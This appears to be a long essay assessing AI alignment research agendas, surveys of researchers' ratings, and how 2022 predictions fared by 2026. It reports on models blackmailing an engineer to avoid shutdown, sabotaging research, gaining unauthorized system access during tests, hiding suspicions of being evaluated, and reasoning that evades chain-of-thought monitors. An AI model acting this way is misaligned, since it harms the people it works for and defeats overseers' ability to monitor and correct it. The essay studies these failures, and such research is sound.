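| Edition | Lines | Mostly | Lines that give a refutation as the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 17 | Ideas | 0 |
| 2024 | 5 | Teams and organizations | 0 |
| 2025 | 2 | Half of a company lab; one research area | 0 |

In 2023, at least ten of the 17 or so lines pointed to something that still existed. Several ideas had been renamed or absorbed, such as "impact measures", which penalize an AI for large side effects and had become work on "power aversion". Two had become ordinary technology. *Appendices to the live agendas* said that "oracle AI", an AI that only answers questions, and "tool AI" now described nearly every language model. It gave no reason for several other entries. One of these was the quantilizer, an AI that picks at random from, say, the best 1% of its options,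 because the very best option may exploit a mistake in its instructions. The main review had a live entry for "mild optimization", which has much the same aim.

By 2024 the entries in the graveyard were employers. One was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, whose causality group had a row in the 2022 map. Work on causal models of agents was still live in 2024, with funding from DeepMind, and in 2025 the Causal Incentives Working Group was among Google DeepMind's safety teams. David Krueger's lab at Cambridge was also in the graveyard, but his lab at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, had a live entry. Under "Old-school OpenAI", the 2024 review listed 14 people who had left the company. The same review also lists at least four of them as researchers on live agendas.

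The 2025 list of discontinued agendas has two entries, half of Meta's research lab FAIR and "Science of Evals", with a pointer to related work. A separate list covers agendas with no public output that year.

Researchers do find that their ideas fail, but the reviewers record this under live agendas. In 2024, the outputs listed for corrigibility included CAST, Max Harms's proposal to make accepting correction an AI's only goal. In 2025, they included *Serious Flaws in CAST*, also by Harms. Matolcsi's critique of heuristic explanations and the paper on tiny mixtures are in live entries too. In 2023, a small group that had set out to study the sharp left turn had a live entry whose only listed output was a postmortem. This makes sense, because somebody has to be working on an idea to discover what is wrong with it, and once everyone has left, there may be nobody to explain the problem.

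Some agendas also disappear from the survey without being listed in the graveyard. QACI, the plan to give an AI a fully formal goal, had 1–10 FTEs in 2024 but no entry in the 2025 theory section. The half-time project on the boundaries between agents and their environment also disappeared from that section. The survey doesn't explain either omission.

### The case of debate

Debate is the clearest example of an agenda that was declared inactive while people were still working on it. It is meant to let a person judge an argument too long to read. Suppose an AI defends a claim with 1,024 steps of reasoning, one of which is wrong. A second AI points to the half that contains the error, then to the half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, only one step is left for the person to check. The method fails when the argument is so obfuscated that the second AI can't find the error either.

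In 2022, Larsen and Lifland listed debate as a DeepMind project that Geoffrey Irving was working on. In November 2023, the graveyard in *Appendices to the live agendas* included the line "Debate is now called Critiques and ERO". "Critiques" are criticisms that a model writes to help a human judge, and "ERO" is presumably externalized reasoning oversight. The 2022 map had listed debate and ERO as separate projects.

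The main review, published the same day, doesn't fit the claim either. Leech listed the 2023 paper *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* in the entry for a collaboration between Anthropic and New York University. The entry for DeepMind's scalable alignment team, under the heading "Adversarial", named Irving but had only a question mark for that year's outputs. Someone who saw both the question mark and the graveyard line could easily have concluded that debate was finished.

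A year later, DeepMind's entry had new names, including Jonah Brown-Cohen, and new work on "doubly efficient" debate, which limits the work required of both the honest debater and the judge. By then Irving was listed at the British government's institute, AISI. In 2025 Arb Research called the entry "Debate" and listed six outputs and researchers at both Google DeepMind and AISI. One output is prover-estimator debate, a new protocol by Brown-Cohen and Irving that responds directly to the weakness in the older version. One AI breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The second AI can therefore express doubt about a long argument without locating the exact flaw.

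AISI researchers and colleagues also sketched a "safety case" (a structured argument that a particular system is safe to use) based on debate. In a related agenda, "asymptotic guarantees", researchers try to prove that methods such as debate would work given enough data, training and network capacity.

The theory of change stayed almost the same across the 2023, 2024 and 2025 entries, which all describe three components: helping people supervise strong AI, making the AI's explanations match its real reasoning, and attacking it to expose rare failures. The entries differed in the agenda's label, the employer of its best-known researcher, and how much had been published that year, none of which shows whether a method works.

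Debate's return isn't evidence that it works. The only critique listed in the 2024 and 2025 entries is a post from 2022, and neither entry indicates whether the new protocols address it. But a funder who relied on the 2023 graveyard would have dismissed debate shortly before a government institute invested in it.

### Four rows that disappeared

Four rows and projects from the 2022 map have no entry under their own names in the 2025 review, and none is in a graveyard. The names and titles in the lists are enough to trace most of the work.

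Team Shard was the group of four to six people behind shard theory. They argued that a reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, and that the learner ends up with a collection of separate motives, or "shards", none of which need be a desire for reward. The group hoped to find out which kinds of training produce good motives. The 2024 reviewers renamed the entry "(Descendents of) shard theory" and described it as "more of an empirical ML agenda".

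In 2025 the theory had no entry, but its researchers were still active. Alex Turner, who was at Google DeepMind, and Alex Cloud are named under inoculation prompting. That work is very close to the group's original question because it tries to control what a reward teaches. Cloud's "gradient routing" moved from the shard theory entry to the one on unlearning. It confines what a network learns from certain data to one part of the network, so that developers can remove it later. A count of agendas would show the theory disappearing, though its ideas had probably become more influential.

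In 2023, Leech listed the agenda of Stuart Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, as "concept extrapolation", with about four people and a solved toy problem. The agenda was missing in 2024. In 2025, Armstrong appears under alignment during a model's initial training, and one of the two outputs listed there is *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Judging by its title, the paper uses the company's old idea of training several classifiers that agree on the known examples and disagree on the ambiguous ones. The agenda may have been left out in 2024 only because the reviewers missed it or nothing came out that year.

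The 2023 appendix describes the work of Encultured, the video game company, only as "making a game", and later lists omit the company. Its co-founder Andrew Critch was worried about several developers racing one another with similarly powerful systems. Arb Research still name Critch under three agendas in the section on multiple agents, which is about the same kind of problem. The reviews don't record whether the game ever tested an AI or what anyone learned from it.

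The fourth, Refine, was Conjecture's incubator for people with unusual ideas about alignment. Larsen and Lifland were both very enthusiastic about it, but it never appeared in a yearly review. An incubator has no method of its own to list, and it produces researchers who go on to work on other things. The reviews name the people on each agenda but not how they got there, so readers can't tell from them whether Refine, one of the most favored approaches in the 2022 map, produced anything.

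## How polls of researchers rate the same agendas

The 2022 map gives the opinions of two people, and the yearly reviewers mostly don't state theirs. In a poll, many researchers rate the same lines of work, so comparing the results with the surveys can help show which features of the surveys come from their authors and format.

### Rating the 2023 review's categories

In 2024, the consultancy AE Studio polled about 125 alignment researchers. It recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong and offering to donate $40 per eligible respondent (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). Most respondents were under 30, about 40% had been in the field for two years or more, and 18% helped lead an alignment organization.

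The respondents rated how promising they found groups of approaches based on the 2023 shallow review. They rated evals and interpretability highest, followed by methods for controlling a model's behavior and goals, then using AI to solve alignment, and finally theory.

The survey seems to have asked only one question about each group of agendas. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* mentions a single question on "controlling the AI" that covered deception, model edits, value alignment and goal robustness. If evals and interpretability also shared a question, a respondent who valued tests for dangerous capabilities but doubted interpretability had to give both the same rating. The ranking therefore depends partly on the 2023 review's headings, which the reviewers have changed in every edition since.

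Respondents were also good at predicting how the others would rank the four groups. They may have known their colleagues well, or they may have absorbed the same consensus, in which case the 125 ratings are much weaker evidence than 125 independent judgments would be. However, most did not expect AGI within five years but wrongly thought that their colleagues did.

According to AE Studio, fewer than one in ten respondents believed that today's methods, including those ranked highest, would solve the core problem before AGI. The company calls the respondents "top alignment researchers", which is an overstatement, since they answered a forum post and most had been in the field for less than two years. Respondents also doubted that existing agendas covered the range of plausible approaches. Berg and colleagues take this as support for pursuing neglected approaches, which is AE Studio's own agenda.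 But they warn against concluding that all theorists should switch to interpretability, and suspect that evals and interpretability are popular because progress there is easier to measure and brings more prestige.

### Rating 105 narrower areas

A year later, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a much more detailed poll. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas in 20 categories. They invited 515 researchers, mainly people whose papers they had picked as examples of work in each area, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. The response rate was therefore 10.3%, although the report gives 10.6%. About half of the respondents were academics.

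Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise. For each area in a category, they said how far they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Importance: solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
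- Tractability: another $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question, including everything under fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability. That left 76:

| Rank | Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
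|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
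| 74 | Why very large networks still generalize ("double descent") | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Hidden biases of training algorithms | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | The geometry of the training problem | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

The top and bottom places both depend on ratings from three or four people. If one of the three who rated the top area's importance had answered "agree" instead of "strongly agree", that area would have come third. The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, or about five per area. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the results are only directional.

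Their list of the 15 most promising areas also contains a mistake. They say every area on it averaged at least 4 on both questions, but numbers 11 and 12 scored 3.86 and 3.50 for tractability. Exactly 15 areas do meet the rule, but the list omits two of them, one about what AI agents reveal to one another and one about aligning AI with several sets of values at once.

### Do respondents favor their own work?

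Favoritism is likely because respondents rated the areas they knew best, and many had probably published in them. O'Brien and colleagues can't check for it because the answers were anonymous and they did not record who worked on what.

But favoritism alone doesn't explain the ranking. Ten to twelve people rated each of the six areas under theory and provable safety, more than rated most other areas, and they presumably chose that category because they knew it. Yet the category's top area ranked only 45th. Either theorists think less of their own field than evals researchers think of theirs, or they grade more strictly. We can't tell which from the poll, because different people rated different categories.

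Comparisons within a category are safer because most of the raters are the same. Among the five approaches to scalable oversight, debate ranked first and training on AI feedback ranked last. Among the seven areas of interpretability, checking whether its methods are reliable ranked first, with 17.50, and analyzing features and circuits ranked last, with 10.86. AE Studio put evals and interpretability in a single group, which would have hidden this difference.

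Theory did poorly in both polls, and neither poll counted papers, so its low standing is not just a result of how the yearly reviewers collect links. But the 2025 poll shares the reviews' bias toward work that is ready to publish, because O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had written papers.

### Superhuman AI or the next two years?

The 2025 poll asks about importance and tractability, and neither question is about superhuman AI. A respondent could give an area 5 for importance because it might prevent human extinction or because it might prevent one large cyberattack, and both answers count the same. The tractability question is explicitly about the next two years. O'Brien and colleagues say that they wanted results funders could act on, and that this puts long-term research at a disadvantage.

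Multiplying the two scores adds to this disadvantage. Importance measures the value of solving the whole problem, while tractability measures only the likelihood of measurable progress toward solving it. A new test of hacking ability is measurable progress almost by definition, even if researchers are no closer to solving the core problem of knowing what a model would do when it matters. A high promise score can therefore be the value of complete success multiplied by the likelihood of a small step.

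This largely explains the clearest conflict with the 2022 map. Six of the top ten areas involve evaluating dangerous capabilities, and Larsen expected such evaluations to give no useful warning if capabilities jumped suddenly. But they could still prevent a disaster involving a weaker system, and respondents could reasonably rate them highly for that reason alone. One respondent worried that research on the top-ranked area could also speed up AI capabilities. Larsen had much the same objection to some safety research, but the poll has no separate column for this kind of harm.

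For other agendas, the comparison looks like this:

| Area in the 2025 poll | Larsen in 2022 | Label in the yearly reviews | Importance | Tractability | Rank of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of untrusted models | Not listed | Worst case | 4.00 | 4.25 | 15 |
| Debate | Listed under DeepMind | Worst case (2024) | 4.10 | 3.50 | 32 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Among the most promising | Worst case (2025) | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 |
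| Verifiable architectures, including guaranteed-safe AI | Not listed | Nearly worst case | 3.92 | 3.33 | 45 |
| Embedded agency, part of agent foundations | Admired, but probably too late | Graveyard (2024) | 3.55 | 3.09 | 59 |
| Features and circuits | Unlikely to scale | Worst case for reverse engineering, average for sparse coding | 3.43 | 3.17 | 60 |
| Training on AI feedback | Doubtful about feedback in general | Average | 3.10 | 2.80 | 69 |

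Areas with a worst-case label rank anywhere from 15th to 60th, which confirms that the label isn't a grade. The other areas rank in nearly the same order as Larsen's. Larsen seemed to judge eliciting latent knowledge and circuits by different standards, but in the poll mostly the same people rated both areas on tractability and importance. They rated the two about equally tractable and eliciting latent knowledge much more important. This gives some support to Larsen's preference, though the ratings come from only about eight people.

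Researchers also seem more hopeful in the 2025 poll than in AE Studio's, though the results are compatible. Of the 53 respondents in 2025, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions, whereas hardly anyone in AE Studio's sample thought current methods would be enough. A field can have many good uses for $10 million and still be unlikely to finish in time.

### What an average hides

Suppose four people rate two areas, giving each a score for importance and then for tractability:

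| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Average scores | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 9 |
| Area B | 5 and 1 | 5 and 1 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 | 3 and 3 | 9 |

Both areas get a promise score of 9, but the results differ if we multiply each person's own two scores. Area A then gets the maximum of 25 from two people and 1 from the other two, while area B gets 5 from all four. A funder willing to take risks might want to look closely at area A, but has no reason to look at area B.

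The 2025 poll had a similar result. The area with the most disagreement was verifiable architectures, which includes guaranteed-safe AI. Twelve people rated its tractability, with an average of 3.33 and a variance of 2.97. The only whole-number ratings that fit those figures are five 5s, one 4, two 3s, one 2 and three 1s. Eight 3s and four 4s would have given the same average. At least seven of the twelve strongly agreed that the area was important, three or four disagreed, and nobody was neutral.

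The seven people who rated the importance of features and circuits were similarly split. Four or five agreed, two or three disagreed, and again nobody was neutral. By contrast, all 16 people who rated the tractability of detecting hidden capabilities gave it a 4 or a 5. The averages therefore summarize opinion fairly well on some kinds of evaluation but poorly on two of the agendas that researchers argue about most.

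O'Brien and colleagues published the variances for the areas with the most and least agreement, so readers can see that these splits exist, but they didn't ask respondents to justify their scores. Respondents may have split over verifiable architectures because they disagree about whether the proofs are feasible, as Dalrymple and a critic did. If so, researchers could test the point in dispute. A written opinion like Larsen's usually gives reasons, so readers who reject them can discount the verdict. O'Brien and colleagues suggest follow-up studies of the reasoning behind the ratings.

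### The 2026 polls

CaML, a research group concerned with alignment and with how AI will affect animals and possible digital minds, ran polls in 2026 that collected reasons for respondents' answers but didn't rank agendas. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* describes how a panel of 14 researchers responded to 14 statements on an 11-point scale from disagree to agree and could explain their answers. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) opened the first round to the public in June.

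One of their statements was that robust alignment requires some intervention during pretraining, a model's initial training on text. A reader objected that no current approach would work and that whatever did work would be completely different. Brazilek replied that this counted as disagreeing, as did the view that training after pretraining is enough. Someone who thinks the current way of building AI can't be made safe would therefore vote the same way as someone who thinks developers can fix it with later training, and even a chart of every vote couldn't distinguish the two views.

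Another statement was that research on giving AI specific values is underrated compared with research on control. One reader agreed, calling control "a waste of time". Another thought control was safer and easier but less reliable, and would rather use it as a stopgap for a few years than rely on an incomplete alignment method that could backfire. They disagree partly about whether a temporary solution is worth having, which a score for either agenda wouldn't show.

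CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* asked people to read most claims about the future as covering roughly the next two years, the same period as in the 2025 poll. One reader complained that their answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how they defined the terms, and wanted questions as precise as those on a forecasting site. An organizer replied that more precise questions might also put people off answering. Another reader changed one answer after learning what CaML meant by the question, and hoped people's written reasons would show how they had understood it.

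## How the 2022 verdicts compare with later results

Larsen's verdicts in the 2022 map are mostly a sentence or two long and have no deadlines, so they need restating before anyone can check them. The table lists five of them, restated as claims, with a grade for each based on results published up to early December 2026.

| Claim | What would support it | What would contradict it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
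| Circuits work won't scale to AGI | Full explanations stay confined to tiny models or single behaviors | Large networks prove as easy to explain as small ones | Supported so far |
| Training models to be helpful and harmless won't help align AGI | Good behavior doesn't extend beyond situations like those in training | It extends to very different situations, and still does in far more capable models | Untested |
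| Overseeing written reasoning is worth pursuing, if training doesn't corrupt it | Overseers learn things from it that they would otherwise miss | Models routinely leave out what matters | Supported, but the method is getting weaker |
| AI won't safely automate alignment research | AI researchers do poor safety work without saying so | Their work holds up, even where people can't easily check it | Contradicted for problems with good tests, untested for the rest |
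| Mathematical theory won't connect with deep learning in time | AGI arrives first | Developers use the theory to train models before then | Untested |

A verdict can be right even if the reason for it is wrong, and only the reason helps predict what will happen with the next model. Larsen expected circuits work to fail because bigger models are harder to interpret. If researchers turned away from it because other work had become more urgent, his prediction would look correct, but the result wouldn't show whether model size was an obstacle.

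In all these tests, researchers could compare the results with something they trusted, such as a benchmark, a scenario they had written or the opinion of experts. But the verdicts are about AGI, and people may have no independent way to check what an AGI does. Good results on today's models can weaken an argument that a method is bound to fail, but they can't show that it will work on an AGI that people can't check.

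### Circuits and the size of models

Larsen would have reconsidered the verdict on circuits if someone had found networks that became easier to interpret as they grew. The work continued as "circuit tracing", a method Anthropic published in 2025 for identifying features inside a model and tracing how they affect one another as the model produces an answer.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) contains a good example of this kind of explanation. The researchers wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence to each question suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. Features that detect harm were interacting with a feature associated with refusal, which reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. When the researchers suppressed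 that one refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%.

The last step is the most convincing, because the researchers used their explanation to change the model's behavior in the way they expected. But they explained only one behavior, on very simple questions, in one of Anthropic's smaller models. They also asked readers to treat the results like preliminary findings a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

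A complete explanation is much further off. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the goal as reading a network like a computer program. Knowing what every feature means wouldn't be enough, because the features are connected through a channel too small to keep them all separate. Two features that never occur together can therefore still have a strong connection. Someone reading the network would mistake that connection for part of the program, although it does nothing useful. Anthropic's researchers had seen many unused connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku and suspected this was the cause. Turner and colleagues trained a single-layer model to study the problem, so four years after Larsen's verdict, researchers were still working out how to read the connections in a tiny network.

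Two of the leading teams have also moved away from the original goal. In 2025, Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse engineering to more practical work after negative results with sparse autoencoders, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported that year in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, but it now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

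This is what we would expect if Larsen was right, but Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Anthropic needs to investigate why its models have misbehaved, and it worries that people will learn less from reading what models write. A team could reach the same decision even if it thought full reverse engineering would work in ten years. Aschenbrenner's 2023 objection that this research would be too slow fits the change at Anthropic better than Larsen's objection about size.

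Some researchers now doubt that large models are as messy as people thought. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire argue that neurons in ordinary modern networks can already be understood individually. They found that neurons are mostly inactive, that short descriptions fit them, and that people can predict when they will fire.

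Nick Cammarata, a co-author who had worked on the original circuits research, goes further in a separate essay. According to Africa's summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, and judged that about 90% of its neurons had one main function, while only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata attributes the earlier impression of disorder partly to weak tools and older network designs. Africa calls the idea a working hypothesis and its most optimistic version highly speculative.

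Neurons have also proved useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. For steering a model's behavior, they were about as good as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to examine unlearning, and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it, which is a serious problem because hidden knowledge may come back.

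None of this quite meets Larsen's condition. Cammarata's figures come from one model, so they can't show whether interpretability improves or declines with size. A better test would be to repeat the audit on several models that differ only in size. If the share of neurons with one main function stayed at 90% or rose as the models got larger, Larsen's reason would be doubtful, even if nobody had yet explained a whole network.

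### A different way to look inside

Larsen also hoped for a new approach to interpretability and thought Anthropic's team was probably the best placed to find one. That judgment has held up fairly well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to turn a model's internal activity into ordinary text.

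The researchers start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first receives a list of numbers **a** from inside the model and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and reconstructs the numbers as **â**. The researchers train both copies to make **â** as close to **a** as possible. Leaving something important out of the description should make the reconstruction worse, so training encourages the first copy to include it.

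The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so the two copies could in principle come to use phrases that help with reconstruction but mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. They also found that descriptions became more informative during training in three models, the largest of which was Claude Opus 4.6.

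Anthropic used the method to examine Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In some cases the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it had not said so. In another test, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than those without.

This is closer to eliciting latent knowledge, which Larsen rated very highly, than to circuits. It reports what a model represents internally without explaining how the model computes it. But it doesn't solve the original problem, because nobody has shown that the reports stay accurate when people have no other way to check them. The later results therefore support the verdict on circuits, but not the broader claim that interpretability won't scale, since researchers are already getting useful information out of large models.

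### Training models to behave well

Larsen thought Anthropic's early work on making models helpful, honest and harmless might improve current models but wouldn't help with AGI, because it didn't address core difficulties such as how a model behaves in situations unlike its training.

The best later evidence comes from a failure that Anthropic reported in 2025. In fictional scenarios written by researchers, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this in *Teaching Claude Why*. Nearly all the data used to train these models in good behavior was ordinary conversation, and the good behavior didn't fully carry over to scenarios where the model had tools and could act on its own.

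That fits Larsen's objection well. Training that was good enough for conversation stopped being good enough when people began to use the models differently, even though the models had not become superhuman.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried several ways to fix it in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

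| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI doesn't misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

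The researchers first showed the model about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations very like the test, but its rate of misbehavior fell surprisingly little, from 22% to 15%. Examples that included good reasons for declining worked much better.

The last row matters most for Larsen's objection. In these conversations, the person has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, whereas in the test the AI has to act for itself. Training on them still worked as well as training on the larger set of scenarios that resembled the test, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated test of misbehavior. The quality of the advice was crucial. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's "constitution", a document about how Claude should behave and why, and misbehavior was 19% when the researchers skipped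 that step.

In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make the model harmless.

Larsen expected a capable AI to deceive people because it had goals of its own, but these results suggest a different cause. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude mostly treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. The models misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. Better examples can correct a bad habit learned from fiction, but they may not work on an AI that understands what its developers want and is pretending to go along with it.

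Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A score near zero on such a test can therefore reflect training on similar scenarios rather than a general improvement in behavior.

Some failures have continued. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe four more kinds in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes four real incidents during security tests that summer. Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three of them, and Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet in the fourth. The testers had deliberately turned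 off the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to poor security and partly to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The company had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every model it released from Opus 4.5 onward, so the methods evidently don't prevent every serious failure. Kutasov and colleagues didn't expect them to. They write that the methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating. They also say they have no systematic evidence on how well the methods work as models get larger.

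Larsen's prediction about current models was right, and if anything too cautious. Evan Hubinger, whom the 2022 map listed for research on deceptive AI, shows how far opinion has moved. In late 2025, Hubinger considered whether to trust the values of Claude 3 Opus or those of an average person, supposing that each could be worked out under ideal conditions. Hubinger thought it was a close call but would probably have chosen Claude, while remaining very worried about future systems.

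The prediction about AGI is untested, but the argument for it is weaker than it was in 2022. Larsen gave no credit for the possibility that training a model to be good in one setting could make it better in very different ones, which now happens to some extent. The verdict depends on whether this would still happen in a system that can tell when people are unable to check its work, and experiments on Sonnet 4 cannot show that.

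### Written reasoning

Larsen thought externalized reasoning oversight would get researchers "a little further", provided that training didn't make the written reasoning impossible for people to understand.

The favorable part has held up. Reading a model's chain of thought became a standard way to monitor it, and has been surprisingly informative on complex tasks. A model that needs to write out its steps to solve a problem can't easily leave out the ones that would reveal misbehavior. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, a 2025 paper listed by Arb Research, makes the same point in its title.

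This protection depends on the model needing to write out its reasoning, and models need to do that less than they used to. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion about leading models in general and warned that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

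For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had suspicions that it was being tested but didn't write them down, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found them only by looking at the model's internal activity. Someone reading the model's reasoning may take good behavior in such a test as evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

So Larsen was right to attach a condition but seems to have worried about the wrong threat. The reasoning can leave things out while staying in readable English, whereas Larsen feared it would turn into a code. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues (2026), found that a model's ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Pretraining, which Larsen had hoped would help keep the reasoning readable, also seems to make writing it down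 less necessary.

Developers can avoid rewarding innocent-looking reasoning by never training on a model's written reasoning, as the later shallow reviews advise. That is still good advice, but it can't stop a better base model from doing more of its reasoning internally. For this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

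The grade is therefore for Larsen's actual opinion, that the approach was worth exploring. Larsen never claimed that it would be enough for AGI.

### AI as an alignment researcher

"AI won't safely automate alignment research" is a stronger claim than any in the map. Larsen liked Conjecture's version of automated alignment research and objected only to OpenAI's, which had no clear answer to deception and needed a period when AI could do useful research but wasn't yet superintelligent.

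Such a period has arrived, at least for some kinds of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments. It gave models eight open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research. The model under test decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while another AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. This separates judgment about experiments from programming skill. Each run ended after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a high-end chip, or after 120 hours of real time.

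Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human result on each as the standard. A researcher who matches that result with half the compute counts as twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human run. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage could be small.

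The top models' efficiency at reaching a given result had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn found no such acceleration in the quality of the final result, where the doubling time was 14.6 months. The trend in quality may matter more for automated alignment research, because reaching a partial solution more efficiently doesn't make it complete.

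TasteVal covers AI research in general, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested alignment directly in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it for about half an hour, and used benchmark scores to improve the method.

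The best methods substantially reduced the faults without much harm to the model's general abilities. They also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and theirs did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

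This contradicts the claim for problems that have a good test of success, where AI can already do useful alignment research. Eight hours isn't long for a human researcher, and the comparison uses the agents' best methods, but the agents' results would be valuable even if people could have matched them with more time.

Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because they are safe to automate. If an agent proposes a bad method, the benchmark shows that it doesn't work, so nobody has to trust the agent. They left out problems such as scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, which have no comparable test. An AI working on those problems could get mistakes or deliberate sabotage past its human supervisors. Aligning superhuman AI is also most likely to depend on solving them.

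In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to compare research proposals, and kept 92 pairs on which agreement was high. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, guessing would reach 60% about one time in 25, so the result is fairly weak evidence that the model could judge the proposals at all.

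*IdeaTaste* (2026), a larger test outside safety, supports the same conclusion. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what people later published in four areas of machine learning and computing. The AI agents were reasonably good at finding the topics that people would work on, but much worse at choosing the specific approaches.

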